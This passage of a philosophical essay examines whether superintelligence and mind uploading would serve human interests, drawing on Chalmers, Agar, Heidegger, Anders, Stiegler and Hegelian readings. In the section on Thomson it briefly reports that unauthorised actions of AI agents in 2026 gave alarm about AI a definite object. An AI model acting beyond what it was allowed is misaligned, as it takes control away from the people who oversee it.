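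Even if people are wrong about their interests, Häggström's objection to paternalism still applies. Another reason not to overrule them is that the people most confident that the technology would benefit everyone are often those who would own it. Once it existed, the public might have no way to hold the owners to their promises.

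## Would people who merged with machines still be the ones who benefited?

People could avoid depending on superintelligent machines, or on their owners, by becoming superintelligent themselves. Chalmers recommends something like this. He sees four options for humans in a world with far more intelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration.

Extinction is bad for the people who die. Under isolation, humans and machines would have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world. Chalmers expects many people to dislike this because it would mean turning their backs on progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, humans would live alongside machines as lesser beings. He doubts this would work, since the machines would think enormously faster than we do, and he fears it would make our lives much less significant. Even if the machines cared about our happiness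 above everything else, he would rather be their peer. The remaining option is integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves.

He argues fairly briefly against isolation and inferiority. Plenty of people live happily among others who are much cleverer, and someone who could expect centuries of good health might gladly accept isolation. Different people could also have different outcomes. If only the rich could afford to integrate, everyone else would be inferior to them as well as to the machines.

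### How to merge with a machine

The mildest way to merge with machines is to enhance the living brain, for instance with implants. Chalmers doubts this would be enough in the long run, because people who wanted to match the machines' speed would probably have to give up their biological core entirely. This move from brain to computer is usually called uploading.

In gradual uploading, tiny devices enter the brain and attach to neurons. Each device learns how its neuron behaves, takes over the neuron's work and moves on to another, until no neurons are left. Alternatively, engineers could scan the whole brain and build a working model of it on a computer. In the kind of scan that many people expect first, they would freeze the brain and examine it layer by layer, which would destroy it. A scan that left the brain unharmed would need much finer imaging than anything in prospect when Chalmers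 wrote in 2010. With either method, enhancement would come after the upload.

An upload benefits the person it came from only if it is conscious and is that person. To argue that it would be conscious, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly what the neurons did. Consciousness could vanish at a single step, fade over many steps, or remain. It would be very strange if replacing one neuron ended consciousness. Fading would be strange too, because the devices would keep the person's behaviour the same. Halfway through, a woman might see only in black and white but sincerely praise the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so out of touch with her own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would remain. The woman's praise is no evidence for this, since she would say the same thing either way. The argument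 depends on how implausible her mistake is, and people convinced that consciousness needs living tissue may accept that she could make it.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers tests whether an upload would be the same person by imagining two ways to upload a man called Dave. In one, devices replace Dave's neurons one at a time. In the other, a scan produces a digital copy, DigiDave, and leaves the original, BioDave, unharmed.

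On the psychological view of personal identity, a person survives as whoever has the right continuity of memory, character and intentions, as long as the earlier mental states cause the later ones. Dave therefore survives gradual replacement. The scan creates a problem because BioDave and DigiDave are both continuous with him. They can't both be Dave, because they would then be the same person, yet one may be eating lunch while the other isn't. Some philosophers add that the continuity must not branch. Taken strictly, this means that copying Dave ends his existence, even though a man who seems to be Dave walks out of the clinic. Others say that a person survives as his closest continuer, which would be BioDave. But DigiDave would then have been Dave if BioDave had died during the scan, and it is odd for a person's existence to depend on what happens to somebody else.

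On the biological view, a person survives only if his brain or his living body does, so BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is somebody new. If Dave's survival depends on his brain, gradual replacement kills him, although it is hard to say when, because losing the first hundredth of it surely doesn't. If it depends on his living body, he might survive with an artificial brain, as people now do with an artificial hip, but he couldn't leave his body for a computer.

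On the further-fact view, someone could know everything about Dave's body and mind at each moment and still not know whether he had survived. Some, but not all, people who hold this view believe in souls. The view allows that there can be a fact about whether Dave survives in both cases, but it doesn't tell us what that fact is. After the scan, it is natural to think that Dave is still BioDave. In the gradual case, Chalmers thinks that Dave very likely survives if his consciousness is continuous. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, is much less confident, because we have no way to track souls or anything else that would have the same role.

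Philosophers disagreed about personal identity in a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites. Of 931 professionals, 34 per cent favoured a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. The survey had no question about uploading, but it had one about a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. On that question, 38 per cent answered that you would survive and 31 per cent that you would die.

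### One per cent at a time

Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, even though he can't decide between these views. Suppose that engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. The argument then goes:

1. At the end of each month, the patient is the same person as at the end of the month before.
2. If that is true of every month, the patient after 100 months is Dave.
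3. So Dave survives with a wholly artificial brain.

Anyone who rejects the first premise must say that some small replacement kills Dave. But the engineers could replace one neuron at a time, and if losing a single neuron can kill him, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us too. Chalmers adds that Dave could stay conscious throughout, and he considers an unbroken stream of consciousness very strong evidence that the same person is still there.

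Chalmers then imagines speeding the process up. If Dave can survive replacement over years, he should be able to survive it over hours or seconds, and it isn't obvious why instant replacement should be different. But the scan supports an equally simple argument for the opposite conclusion. DigiDave, the upload, isn't Dave while BioDave, the original, is alive, and killing BioDave could hardly turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive scanning but would hesitate to undergo it, though he would be happy to upload gradually.

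The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that anyone could survive either procedure. They object that a destructive scan could make a person jump from Australia to the United States without passing through the places in between, and that objects don't behave like this. In his reply to critics, Chalmers points out that a university can move to another town by decree, as he imagines Yale did when it moved to New Haven. The example shows that some objects can jump, but it is less reassuring about survival, because a university is more or less wherever people agree that it is, and agreement can't settle whether a person will wake up after the scan.

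Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading involves a similar jump, when the computer assembles its data and the copy comes into being. Chalmers answers that there is no such moment, because a complete working mind is present all along, first with 99 per cent of its biological parts, then with 98, and so on. Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserved the continuity of consciousness, engineers could upload the same person to two places. Chalmers replies that the new parts have to work together with what remains of the brain. A second set of parts that had no effect on the brain would only be a backup, and two sets that both drove it would form a single system. If the two sets later separated, Dave would have split, a hard case that might also arise without uploading if surgeons divided his brain while he was awake.

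Weir repeats two of their other objections, which are harder to answer. First, Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who have been uploaded, hardly anyone will believe that uploading kills, but a perfect replica would convince them just as well. Second, an unbroken stream of consciousness guarantees survival only if it belongs to one person throughout, and Chalmers has to show that it does. In his reply to critics, he concedes that a stream with one subject at the start and another at the end is not obviously inconceivable.

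Weir also says he could probably survive if a Lego brick replaced 1 per cent of his brain, but that it wouldn't follow that he could survive with a brain made of Lego. The comparison is a little unfair, because the bricks would damage his mind, while Chalmers's circuits would preserve it. But that difference shows that he would survive with the circuits only if we already accept the psychological view.

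Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, gives a better reason for trusting gradual replacement more than scanning. He argues that ordinary objects persist partly because their earlier states cause their later ones from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. A tree that gradually replaces its parts is still the same tree, but swapping all its cells at once would produce a new one. Similarly, if one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and was rebuilt from the original matter, the result would be a replica. Gradual replacement involves a great deal of immanent causation, while a scan involves little or none. This would explain why a person who would survive gradual replacement could die if the process were fast enough. The argument helps only if people persist in roughly the way trees do, and even then it would be hard to say what speed would be too fast.

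### What if survival isn't a deep fact?

Chalmers also takes seriously the deflationary view that, beyond the biological, causal and psychological continuities between Dave and the upload, there is nothing to discover about whether Dave survives. Parfit held a similar view and concluded that survival isn't what matters. If engineers uploaded Dave to two computers, neither upload could be Dave. But if uploading him to one computer would be as good as ordinary survival, it would be absurd for him to dread the creation of a second upload as he dreads death.

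Weir thinks this creates a dilemma for people who hope to become posthumans, beings who come from humans but no longer share the human form of life. Their motive is to escape death, which is reasonable only if survival is a deep fact. But when they explain why becoming posthuman is possible, they tend to say survival is just continuity. If Parfit is right, they can't rely on both claims.

The dilemma is a weaker objection to uploading than it seems, because it applies to every other future too. Chalmers notes that on the deflationary view, you don't survive until tomorrow morning in the deep sense either, and uploading may not be much worse than waking up. On that view, the 1,400 years of healthy life that Bostrom hopes for would also lose some of their value to the people who lived them. According to Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to a symposium on Chalmers's paper, the psychologist Susan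 Blackmore finds the deflationary view exhilarating and liberating. Chalmers says he can't stop caring about his own future, whether or not he has a reason to.

### Agar's wager

People may have to decide whether to upload without being able to settle these questions. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that uploading would be irrational, drawing on John Searle's argument that machines cannot think. If Searle is right, an upload is an unconscious imitation, and the person who chose it is dead. Agar accepted that Searle might be wrong. But as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) describes the argument, he assumed that by the time anyone could upload, people would have other advanced ways to enhance themselves and live longer. Uploading would then risk a good life for a modest gain, and Agar thought any chance of death made this irrational. According to a discussion published by IEET,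 a technology-ethics institute, his argument applies to uploading by scanning, not by gradual replacement.

Neil Levy replies to Agar in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might kill you can't guide action, because too many ordinary actions would break it. He also thinks Agar understates the benefits of uploading.

Levy is right about the rule, but a weaker version of the wager still holds. Uploading is a gamble that can be assessed with the same arithmetic as Bostrom's choice between launching now and never. For somebody with 40 years left who could have 1,400 as an upload, uploading is the better bet if the chance of surviving it is above about 3 per cent. But if medicine already offers 1,400 healthy years and life as an upload would be only twice as good, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. So the strength of the wager depends mainly on Agar's assumption about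 medicine.

A dying person has very little to lose and could reasonably choose a scan even if it might not preserve them. Chalmers also considers people who die before uploading is possible. A superintelligence might one day rebuild them from frozen brains, or from recordings and writings. But reconstructing a man who had an identical twin would in effect reconstruct the twin as well, so the result seems more like the birth of another twin than the man's return.

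A young, healthy person has time to wait, but waiting may not help much, because every successful copy would report that it had survived, whether or not it had.

### Is survival enough?

Even if Dave survives, he may not get what he wanted. Agar argues in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that many of the experiences and achievements we value most depend on human-level capacities. We care about Jane Austen's fiction because of what it tells us about human beings, and we care about the distinctively human ways we relate to the people closest to us. He thinks losing these things would make a future existence less valuable to us.

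Suppose a retired nurse chooses gradual uploading because she wants more time with her husband and her choir. After decades of upgrades, she thinks a thousand times faster than before. Her husband chose to stay as he was, and when he says a ten-second sentence, it feels to her like nearly three hours. Choral music now seems to her like a few obvious patterns. She rarely thinks about her husband or the choir, but she is happier than she has ever been because she enjoys pleasures she once could not have understood.

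A hedonist will say that uploading was good for the nurse. A desire theorist has to decide whether to count the desires she has now or the ones she had when she agreed to it. She got the extra time, but she lost interest in what she wanted it for. Children outgrow their wishes too, and growing up isn't bad for them, which is a good reason to doubt that changing your concerns is always a loss. But adults know what a child is growing into and can tell her something about it, while the only people who could vouch for the nurse's new life are those whose minds engineers have already altered.

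Agar quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who asks why people couldn't become posthuman gradually. A gradual change would at least let the nurse stop when she wanted to. But each upgrade would slightly alter her concerns, and she would judge the next one by those altered concerns. She might approve of every step and still end up with a life she would have refused at the start. Smaller steps improve her chances of surviving, but they also make the loss harder to notice.

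People who merged with machines to keep up with them would also find it difficult to stop enhancing themselves. Weir concludes that people who value continuity with their future selves should prefer enhancements that change them as little as possible. That seems sensible, but modestly enhanced people would still be inferior to the machines, the outcome Chalmers wanted to avoid. People may therefore have to choose between matching the machines and remaining the sort of people who would enjoy doing so.

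### Making way for something better

After enough upgrades, it may make little difference whether a person became a posthuman or a posthuman replaced them. Some people would accept replacement openly. On the worthy-successor view, humans should be willing to make way for beings whose lives would be better than ours, just as parents may hope that their children will surpass them. The argument is roughly:

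1. Other beings could be wiser, happier and kinder than humans.
2. A world full of such beings would be better than a world full of humans.
3. So it would be good if they replaced us.

Weir quotes Bostrom's remark that we can value things other than ourselves and might be satisfied if only some aspects of us survived and flourished. The remark shows how someone could care about the future without expecting to be in it, though it doesn't commit Bostrom to replacing everyone.

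The argument has a gap, because the better beings could exist alongside us. Its defenders have to show that there isn't room for both, or that the resources we use would do more good elsewhere. The new beings also have to be conscious, or their lives may have no value for anyone.

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about agent-neutral value, not about what is good for us. If a hospital gave your bed to a patient who would benefit more from it, that might be the best use of the bed, but it would not serve your interests.

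Some people want humanity to have worthy successors, and replacement would give them what they want, but people can want things that are bad for them. A soldier who dies to save his friends gets what he wanted, and we call it a sacrifice because he loses his life. Most parents who hope their children will surpass them don't expect the children to kill them, and many people don't want successors of this kind. It might still be right for humans to make the sacrifice, but they would be giving up their own interests by doing so.

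## Why do Heidegger and the thinkers who follow him object to the question itself?

Chalmers, Bostrom and their critics disagree about how a superintelligence would help or harm people, but they all treat it as a means to human ends. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) thought this was the wrong way to start thinking about any modern technology. In his 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, he argues that the habit of seeing everything as a means is itself the essence of modern technology. If so, people who ask only whether a machine will serve their interests have already adopted the outlook they ought to be examining. Heidegger spoke six years before Good first wrote about an explosion in machine intelligence, and his examples are dams and coal mines, but philosophers have since applied his argument to AI.

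### Correct, but not yet true

Technology is commonly seen as a means to an end and as a human activity. Heidegger calls this view "uncannily correct", since it covers a jet aircraft as well as a sawmill in a Black Forest valley. But he argues that it also leads people to think everything depends on handling the means properly, so they try more urgently to master technology the more it threatens to slip out of their control. Alignment research fits this description closely.

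Heidegger holds that a statement can be correct without showing what a thing is. Someone could correctly describe a wedding as an expensive event after which everyone goes home, yet not understand what a wedding is.

Heidegger then asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause, and he turns to Aristotle's four causes. A silver chalice needs the silver, its shape, the religious rite it is for, and a silversmith. We now think of the smith as the real cause and the rest as conditions, but Heidegger claims the Greeks held all four jointly responsible for the chalice. The smith considers the other three and brings them together, so that something hidden can come into the open. Heidegger calls this bringing-forth, a kind of revealing. He concludes that technology is primarily a way in which things are revealed to people, and only secondarily a set of tools.

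This step relies heavily on what certain Greek words once meant, which can't establish what technology is now. But the conclusion is plausible without that evidence. A logger, a botanist and a child playing hide-and-seek see different things in the same wood, and what they can do there affects what they see.

### From the windmill to the power station

Modern technology also reveals things, but it does so by making demands on them. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, but a mining district appears as a deposit of coal, which people stockpile so that its heat is ready when a factory needs it. In Heidegger's best-known example, a wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for centuries and left the river as it was, while a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water power. He grants that people can still look at the Rhine, but he says it is there for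 tour groups sent by the vacation industry.

Heidegger calls things that count only as available for further use the "standing-reserve". An airliner on a runway is standing-reserve because it matters only as a guarantee that transport is available. Enframing (*Gestell*, an everyday German word for a rack or frame) is his name for the whole way of understanding in which everything appears as standing-reserve. Nobody invented this way of understanding, as someone might invent a machine or a policy.

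This contrast can look nostalgic, since medieval landowners dammed rivers to drive their mills and felled forests for money, and ancient slave owners bought human beings as equipment. Heidegger denies that he wants to revive the past, and his contrast concerns how things appear to people, not how well people lived. The best reply on his behalf is that people have long treated some things as stock, but treating everything that way is new. A Roman who bought slaves might still have believed that a river belonged to a god. This reply preserves the contrast, though the river's sacredness would have done little for the slaves.

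Heidegger argues that people are treated as resources too, and points to talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works to supply an industry with cellulose. The cellulose is made into paper for newspapers and magazines, which produce public opinion to order. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds that we take holidays to "recharge our batteries" so that we can be more productive when we get back.

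AI companies have extended this chain. They collect what people have written as raw material for training, pay other people to rate the results, and sell systems to employers whose staff then have to adapt to them. In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, the philosopher Iain Thomson (2025) mentions a program for screening job applications that gave candidates extra points for mentioning baseball and took points away for softball. It had learnt this from the records of a company that favoured men. A follower of Heidegger would agree with the ordinary criticism that the program sorted people unfairly, but would add that even a fair program would have treated the applicants as stock to be sorted.

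Heidegger doesn't think that people ever become mere stock, because they also do the ordering. He thinks they come closest to it just when they see themselves as lords of the earth. In *The Turning* (1962), he writes that technology keeps seeming to be a means in human hands, when in truth human beings are being "ordered forth to lend a hand" to it. Though this may remind the reader of Vinge's claim that competition would defeat any law against a singularity, Heidegger's point doesn't depend on rivalry. Even a developer with no competitors might look at a mind and see a capacity to be increased.

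### What is wrong with asking what serves us?

Applied to superintelligence, the objection goes roughly like this:

1. To ask whether superintelligence would serve human interests is to treat it as a means, and to treat those interests as something it could supply in larger or smaller amounts.
2. Under enframing, this is how everything shows up, including people.
3. So the question takes enframing for granted, and no answer to it can tell us whether enframing is good for us.

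Bostrom's calculations illustrate this, since they represent a person only as a risk of death and a weight for the quality of a year. Adding the things that Kulveit found missing, such as our children's happiness, wouldn't satisfy a follower of Heidegger, because each would become one more quantity to increase. Even the surgery analogy presents mortality as a fault to be repaired, and the model leaves out any other way people might relate to the fact that they will die.

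But the first premise is too strong. People asked what was good for them long before modern technology, and a mother who wonders whether a school would suit her daughter isn't treating the girl as stock. She may be paying closer attention to her than anyone else does. An objective-list theorist who thinks friendship is good for people isn't treating them as stock either, since part of what makes a friend valuable is that you don't regard him as a supply of friendship. So the objection applies best to those questions about interests that people have made precise enough to compute. That precision also makes the questions useful. Without it, Bostrom could not have shown how much depends on the speed of safety research.

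A dying patient is a harder case for Heidegger. If a man of forty has motor neurone disease and a superintelligence could cure it, it's not clear how he should respond to being told that his wish for a cure belongs to a mode of revealing. The best reply is that Heidegger never denied the man's interest in a cure. He accepted that technology is a means, and medicine is a means to health. He also thought that awareness of death gives a life its shape, but this doesn't mean the man should die at forty. Heidegger could add that a doctor may see the man as a particular person or as a unit in the clinic's supply of patients, and that people might lose sight of this difference in a medical system that cures him very efficiently.

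That is true, but he would take the cure from either doctor. His interest in being cured therefore doesn't depend on the metaphysics, and neither do the interests of everyone else who is dying. Heidegger can still object to letting those interests decide every other question. Curing the man gives no reason to redesign him or to turn the nearest star into computers.

I think Heidegger ranks the dangers wrongly, even on his own terms. He holds that the threat doesn't come primarily from potentially lethal machines, because the actual threat has already reached us in our essence. Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, reads him as claiming that modern technology prevents human beings from encountering their own essence and living in the light of it. But Heidegger also believes that truth needs human beings if it is to come to light. If a machine killed everyone,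 enframing would end, but so would every better way of seeing the world, so he has as much reason as Yudkowsky to fear that outcome.

### Counting and recounting

*La pregunta por la técnica en la era de la cibernética* (Maureira-Velásquez, 2024, in the Spanish journal *Pensamiento*) uses Heidegger to read three writers on the future of machines. Maureira-Velásquez points out that Bostrom's idea of intelligence, skill at finding means to ends, matches the calculative thinking that Heidegger blamed for the modern age. Both men believe that technology endangers humanity, but Heidegger steps back to ask what technology is, while Bostrom hopes to save us by amplifying intelligence and giving it our values in time.

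Bostrom could answer that skill at finding means can serve any end, so a superintelligence could use it to protect poetry or monasteries if people wanted that. This is a good answer to the charge that he cares only about efficiency, but a weaker one to the charge that he treats values as a specification for engineers to settle and load before a deadline. People usually discover what they value by living with it for years, and they may not be able to write it down first.

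Kurzweil goes further than Bostrom. He regards information, not matter or energy, as the fundamental reality, and expects humans and machines to fuse and then fill the universe with intelligence by reorganising its matter. Bostrom has also described self-copying probes that would use asteroids, planets and stars as resources for making more probes. A universe in which every star is available for use is a clear example of what Heidegger calls standing-reserve.

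Maureira-Velásquez makes his main complaint with a pun on the Spanish verb *contar*, which means both to count and to tell a story. He thinks Bostrom and Kurzweil keep the first sense and treat the second as a residue to be overcome. Kurzweil does say that machines will have emotional and moral intelligence, but Maureira-Velásquez points out that this turns even feeling into a kind of intelligence, to be amplified like the rest.

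The third writer, Kevin Kelly, calls technology the seventh kingdom of life and expects humans, machines and nature to grow together into one organism. He leaves more room for waste, saying that productivity is for robots, that people are good at squandering time, and that science depends on experiments that fail. On Maureira-Velásquez's reading, however, the wasted time and failed experiments are needed because they help intelligence become more effective. A follower of Heidegger ought to be suspicious of this, because it makes even wasting time useful.

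Maureira-Velásquez also faults Bostrom for judging the machine by what it means for human survival. The criticism has some basis in Heidegger, who thought that people in a technological age wrongly believe they meet only themselves wherever they look. But anyone asking whether a singularity would be good for humans has to judge it from a human point of view, so doing so is not a fault.

Thomson is more interested in the people building the machines. He describes OpenAI's mission as creating a superintelligence that would deal with humanity's problems better than humanity can. He calls this "a barely displaced theological urge", and recalls Heidegger's warnings that people should not try to manufacture their own gods. He may well be right about the urge, but a hope can resemble a religious one and still be reasonable. For example, people prayed for protection from smallpox long before a vaccine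 provided it.

Thomson also borrows Heidegger's distinction between fear and anxiety. Fear has an object, such as a bear, while anxiety has none and shows that people no longer feel at home in their world. Thomson suspects that much of the alarm about AI is anxiety. The only evidence he could find for the apocalyptic worries was that language models sometimes develop abilities their programmers didn't foresee. The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 have since given the alarm a more definite object. His distinction is more useful for describing the feeling, common among people who don't expect AI to kill anyone, that their own skills and habits belong to a world that is disappearing.

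### Ashamed of having been born

Günther Anders, a student of Heidegger's, called that feeling Promethean shame in *The Obsolescence of Humanity* (1956). He meant the shame people feel when faced with the quality of the things they have made. In 1942 he had visited an exhibition of machines in California with a friend who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if embarrassed to have brought such clumsy instruments among such perfect ones.

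According to an essay published by the Hannah Arendt Center, Anders thought we feel this shame because we are born rather than made. Nobody designed us to a specification, we wear out, and we have no spare parts. Next to a good device, a human being looks badly designed, and we would rather be products. The essay links this to Kurzweil's wish to merge with the digital realm. Anders's account fits uploading closely, since an upload would have the replaceable parts and regular upgrades he thought we envied in machines.

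One objection is that a person can want a new hip without wanting to be a product. Anders remembered seeing, at fifteen, a row of soldiers without legs leaning against the wall of a railway station, probably in Liège. Those men needed better artificial limbs, and there was nothing shameful in wanting them. A wish also isn't foolish just because it began in embarrassment.

The idea of Promethean shame works better against arguments that compare us with machines. Chalmers, for example, objects to living as the inferior of caring machines, but such a life need lack nothing except equality with them, and somebody who had never compared himself with a machine might be perfectly content with it. The worthy-successor view relies on a similar comparison, since accepting it means seeing humans as an earlier model. If Anders is right, some of the desires that a singularity would satisfy come from machines,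 and a desire theorist has to decide how much those desires should count.

Anders also argued that the standard for what people ought to do had moved from people to devices, so that "What can be done counts now as what ought to be done." He rejected the claim that we are always free to switch the devices off or not to buy them. Devices together make up the world we live in, he said, so they aren't a means that we could use or refuse, and a private strike leaves that world as it was. This is a more serious problem for individuals than for governments. One person can't opt out of a world with superintelligence in it, but states did agree to stop using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

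### Poison and remedy

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) took a good deal from Heidegger but rejected the idea that humans had an essence that technology could spoil. The first volume of his *Technics and Time* (1994) starts from a Greek myth. Epimetheus had to give each animal its powers, but he used them all up before he got to the humans. His brother Prometheus stole fire and technical skill to make up for the mistake. Stiegler concludes that people have never been complete without their tools. They keep their memories in tools and writing as well as in their heads, and each generation becomes human by taking over what earlier ones left there.

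So technology can't be merely an outside intrusion on human life. Stiegler called it a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for a drug that can be a poison or a remedy. Plato used the word in the *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would ruin people's memories. The king was partly right, but writing also let people check a long proof or compare two versions of a law, and they learnt to think in ways that unaided memory could not support.

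Stiegler worried most about what he called proletarianisation, the loss of knowledge to machines. Marx had described how a craftsman's skill passes into the machine, leaving a worker who only tends it. Stiegler thought consumers were losing the knowledge of how to live in much the same way, as marketing and services took over cooking, raising children and entertainment. He thought experts could lose their knowledge too. In 2008 Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, told Congress that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world worked. Stiegler took this as a sign that even the people in charge of the financial system no longer understood it.

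Stiegler didn't want people to keep every old skill. Most lost skills may not matter, and hardly anyone misses the slide rule. His account suggests judging a tool by whether people gain new knowledge from it in return for the skills they lose. If a program does a girl's algebra homework, she ends up knowing less than she otherwise would, but a program built on the same model could teach her algebra instead.

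This helps with the complaint that Heidegger's account is too general. In his essay, a dam, a radar station and modern farming all belong to enframing, and a vaccine presumably would as well. An account that applies equally to all of them can't tell us which to build. Heidegger's best reply is that he wasn't trying to sort devices. He was describing the background against which people sort them, much as somebody might describe a language without recommending any of its sentences. That is a fair defence, but it means that readers who have to choose between technologies need something else. Stiegler gives them a way to choose that still takes the larger worry seriously. (The philosopher Yuk Hui, who worked with Stiegler, objects to a different generality, the assumption that all cultures share one history of technology.)

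The test also matters for prudential interest, in a way Bostrom or Chalmers could accept. To judge whether a machine is serving them, people have to know something about medicine, money, law and their own lives. If they leave all of that to the machine, they may be as badly placed as the six-year-old king who couldn't tell whether his regent was governing well. A superintelligence might be the best teacher anyone has ever had, but teaching people to do a job takes longer than doing it for them, and busy people will usually ask it to do the job.

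### Where the danger is

Heidegger ends with some hope. He quotes two lines in which the poet Hölderlin says that where there is danger, the saving power grows as well. Heidegger thinks this holds here because enframing is only one way things can show themselves. People who notice this have already seen something that enframing hides, that the world can show itself differently and needs them for that to happen. He notes that the Greeks used the same word, *techne*, for craft and fine art, and wonders whether art might help us see things as more than resources, though he admits that nobody can tell.

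Thomson thinks that technology is transforming us in ways we mostly can't grasp, and that coming to understand this turns technology's danger into a promise. On his reading of Heidegger, thinking means responding creatively to what we only partly understand, without settling too soon on a ready-made answer. A radiologist who learns that a program has found tumours in scans she had passed as clear might respond as Anders feared and conclude that she is an inferior instrument, or she might become curious about what else there is to see in a scan.

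This is appealing, but it offers little guidance to decision-makers, such as a minister who must soon decide whether to license a training run. Heidegger states that human activity can never directly counter the danger, and recommends fostering the saving power "here and now and in little things".

Rudi Capra's *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* (2026) tries to make the advice more practical. Capra understands *Gelassenheit*, or releasement, Heidegger's word for a freer relation to technology, as using technology critically without rejecting it. He compares it with a chapter of the Daoist classic *Daodejing* about a small state whose people have boats, chariots and weapons but leave them unused, though they could use them if they had to. The opposite danger is using technology out of habit. Capra suggests that if translation software keeps improving, learning a foreign language may come to seem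 pointless, and people will lose an ability without anyone forcing them to give it up.

This idea favours keeping up skills that machines have made unnecessary and building systems that people can do without. It would have counted against releasing a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, even a friendly one. But a small state can leave its weapons unused only if its neighbours do the same, and Capra's example doesn't show how to deal with an ambitious neighbour.

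The clearest case of Heidegger guiding anyone in this field is Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher. Early AI researchers assumed that skilled people follow hidden rules, which programmers could discover and write down. Dreyfus used Heidegger to argue that skill comes from practice and from a feel for the situation. Thomson says that this criticism helped to inspire later programmers to build systems that learn, even though Dreyfus was deeply sceptical about AI. So Heidegger's philosophy has had practical consequences, but they came from his account of everyday skill rather than his account of technology. Dreyfus's use of it resulted in advice on how to build AI and didn't settle whether to build it.

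A defender of Heidegger might say that the minister's Friday decision is the wrong test, because this kind of reflection changes which options seem worth considering. A reader who took Heidegger seriously might ask why the choice had been reduced to launching now, later or never, and who would gain from that. This is a real contribution, but it works slowly, and the machines may be built before it has an effect.

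### Heidegger's politics

Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933, the year he became rector of Freiburg University, and remained a member until 1945. After the war the authorities banned him from teaching, and he returned to the classroom only in 1951. His private notebooks, published from 2014 onward, contain antisemitic passages. Thomson points out that Heidegger consistently opposed the biological racism behind Nazi eugenics, and that he had hoped, vainly and even megalomaniacally, to remake the movement to fit his own philosophy.

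None of this shows that he was wrong about the Rhine. A bad man can make a valid argument, and anyone can check whether "human resources" is a revealing phrase. But his politics are relevant to his philosophy of technology, because he connected the two himself. In 1953, the year of the technology lecture, he published an old lecture course that still referred to the "inner truth and greatness" of the Nazi movement, which he explained in the printed text as the encounter between modern humanity and global technology.

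Heidegger made a more damaging comparison in an earlier version of the essay, a lecture he gave in Bremen in 1949. The published text includes the sentence "Agriculture is now the mechanized food industry." In the lecture, he added that this was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. A theory that groups a combine harvester with Auschwitz, without distinguishing them further, misses what matters most about either. This is the objection about generality again, and the reply that he wasn't trying to sort devices is much harder to defend here.

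Heidegger's account of enframing also calls for caution because he presents it as something sent by history that no one decided on. He denies that it is a fate that compels people, but his language makes it easy to forget that particular people build the dams and the data centres, and could be asked to answer for them. He had a personal interest in such responsibility being forgotten. Readers who apply his account to AI should identify the people responsible.

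One can do so and keep much of the analysis. Anders was Jewish and left Germany in 1933. He adopted much of what Heidegger, his teacher, had taught him about technology, then spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, naming Hiroshima and Nagasaki to audiences who would have preferred another subject.

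## Do Hegelian and posthumanist philosophers see the singularity as humanity's completion or its end?

In *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman (2008) argues that Kurzweil and others who look forward to a singularity draw, knowingly or not, on theosis, the old Christian teaching that human beings can become godlike. Paul wrote that the whole creation would one day be freed from corruption along with the children of God. In 1515 Martin Luther wrote, "God becomes man, in order that man should become God."

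Luther added that people can't raise themselves by their own efforts, so God has to reach down to them. Kurzweil drops the need for God's help and expects humans to build beings who will fill the universe with intelligence until it wakes up, which he calls "about as close to God as I can imagine".

### How spirit comes to know itself

Zimmerman links Luther to Kurzweil through G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), who studied theology at Tübingen. Hegel's central term is *Geist*, usually translated as spirit or mind. It is roughly the reason at work in nature and human history, and at first it doesn't know what it is.

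Hegel thought that no mind can find out what it is just by looking inward. A composer may believe she has a symphony in her head, but she learns what she really had by writing it down, hearing an orchestra play it and recognising it as hers. Hegel thought that God was in a similar position. On Zimmerman's reading, the process goes like this:

1. Spirit begins as a mere potential for freedom and self-knowledge.
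2. It takes on an outward form as nature, which seems to have nothing to do with mind.
3. Conscious beings appear within nature, and spirit thinks through them.
4. These beings discover rational laws in nature and create rational institutions of their own.
5. They come to see that the world is not alien to reason, and in their understanding spirit finally knows itself and is free.

The process is painful because each stage of history breaks down before the next can preserve what was right in it. Hegel called history a "slaughter-bench" and accepted that a great man with a large purpose will harm many innocent people.

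For Hegel, history completes humanity, because spirit can know itself only through human minds and its freedom exists in the lives of citizens in a modern state. Kurzweil thinks posthumans will have to finish the process, because most of the universe is still unconscious matter and human bodies are too frail to change that. Spirit could then be completed even if humanity ended. Zimmerman compares humans in this picture to relay runners about to pass on the baton.

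Even Hegel's version of humanity's completion offers little to the people who live through it. A conscript who died at Jena in 1806, while Hegel was finishing the *Phenomenology of Spirit* there, gained nothing from the constitutional states that came later. Kurzweil's version could leave everyone in the conscript's position. Zimmerman worries that people who believe they serve a cosmic purpose will feel entitled to harm many others, and he notes that people have often committed atrocities because they thought God wanted them to.

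### What a religious ancestry proves

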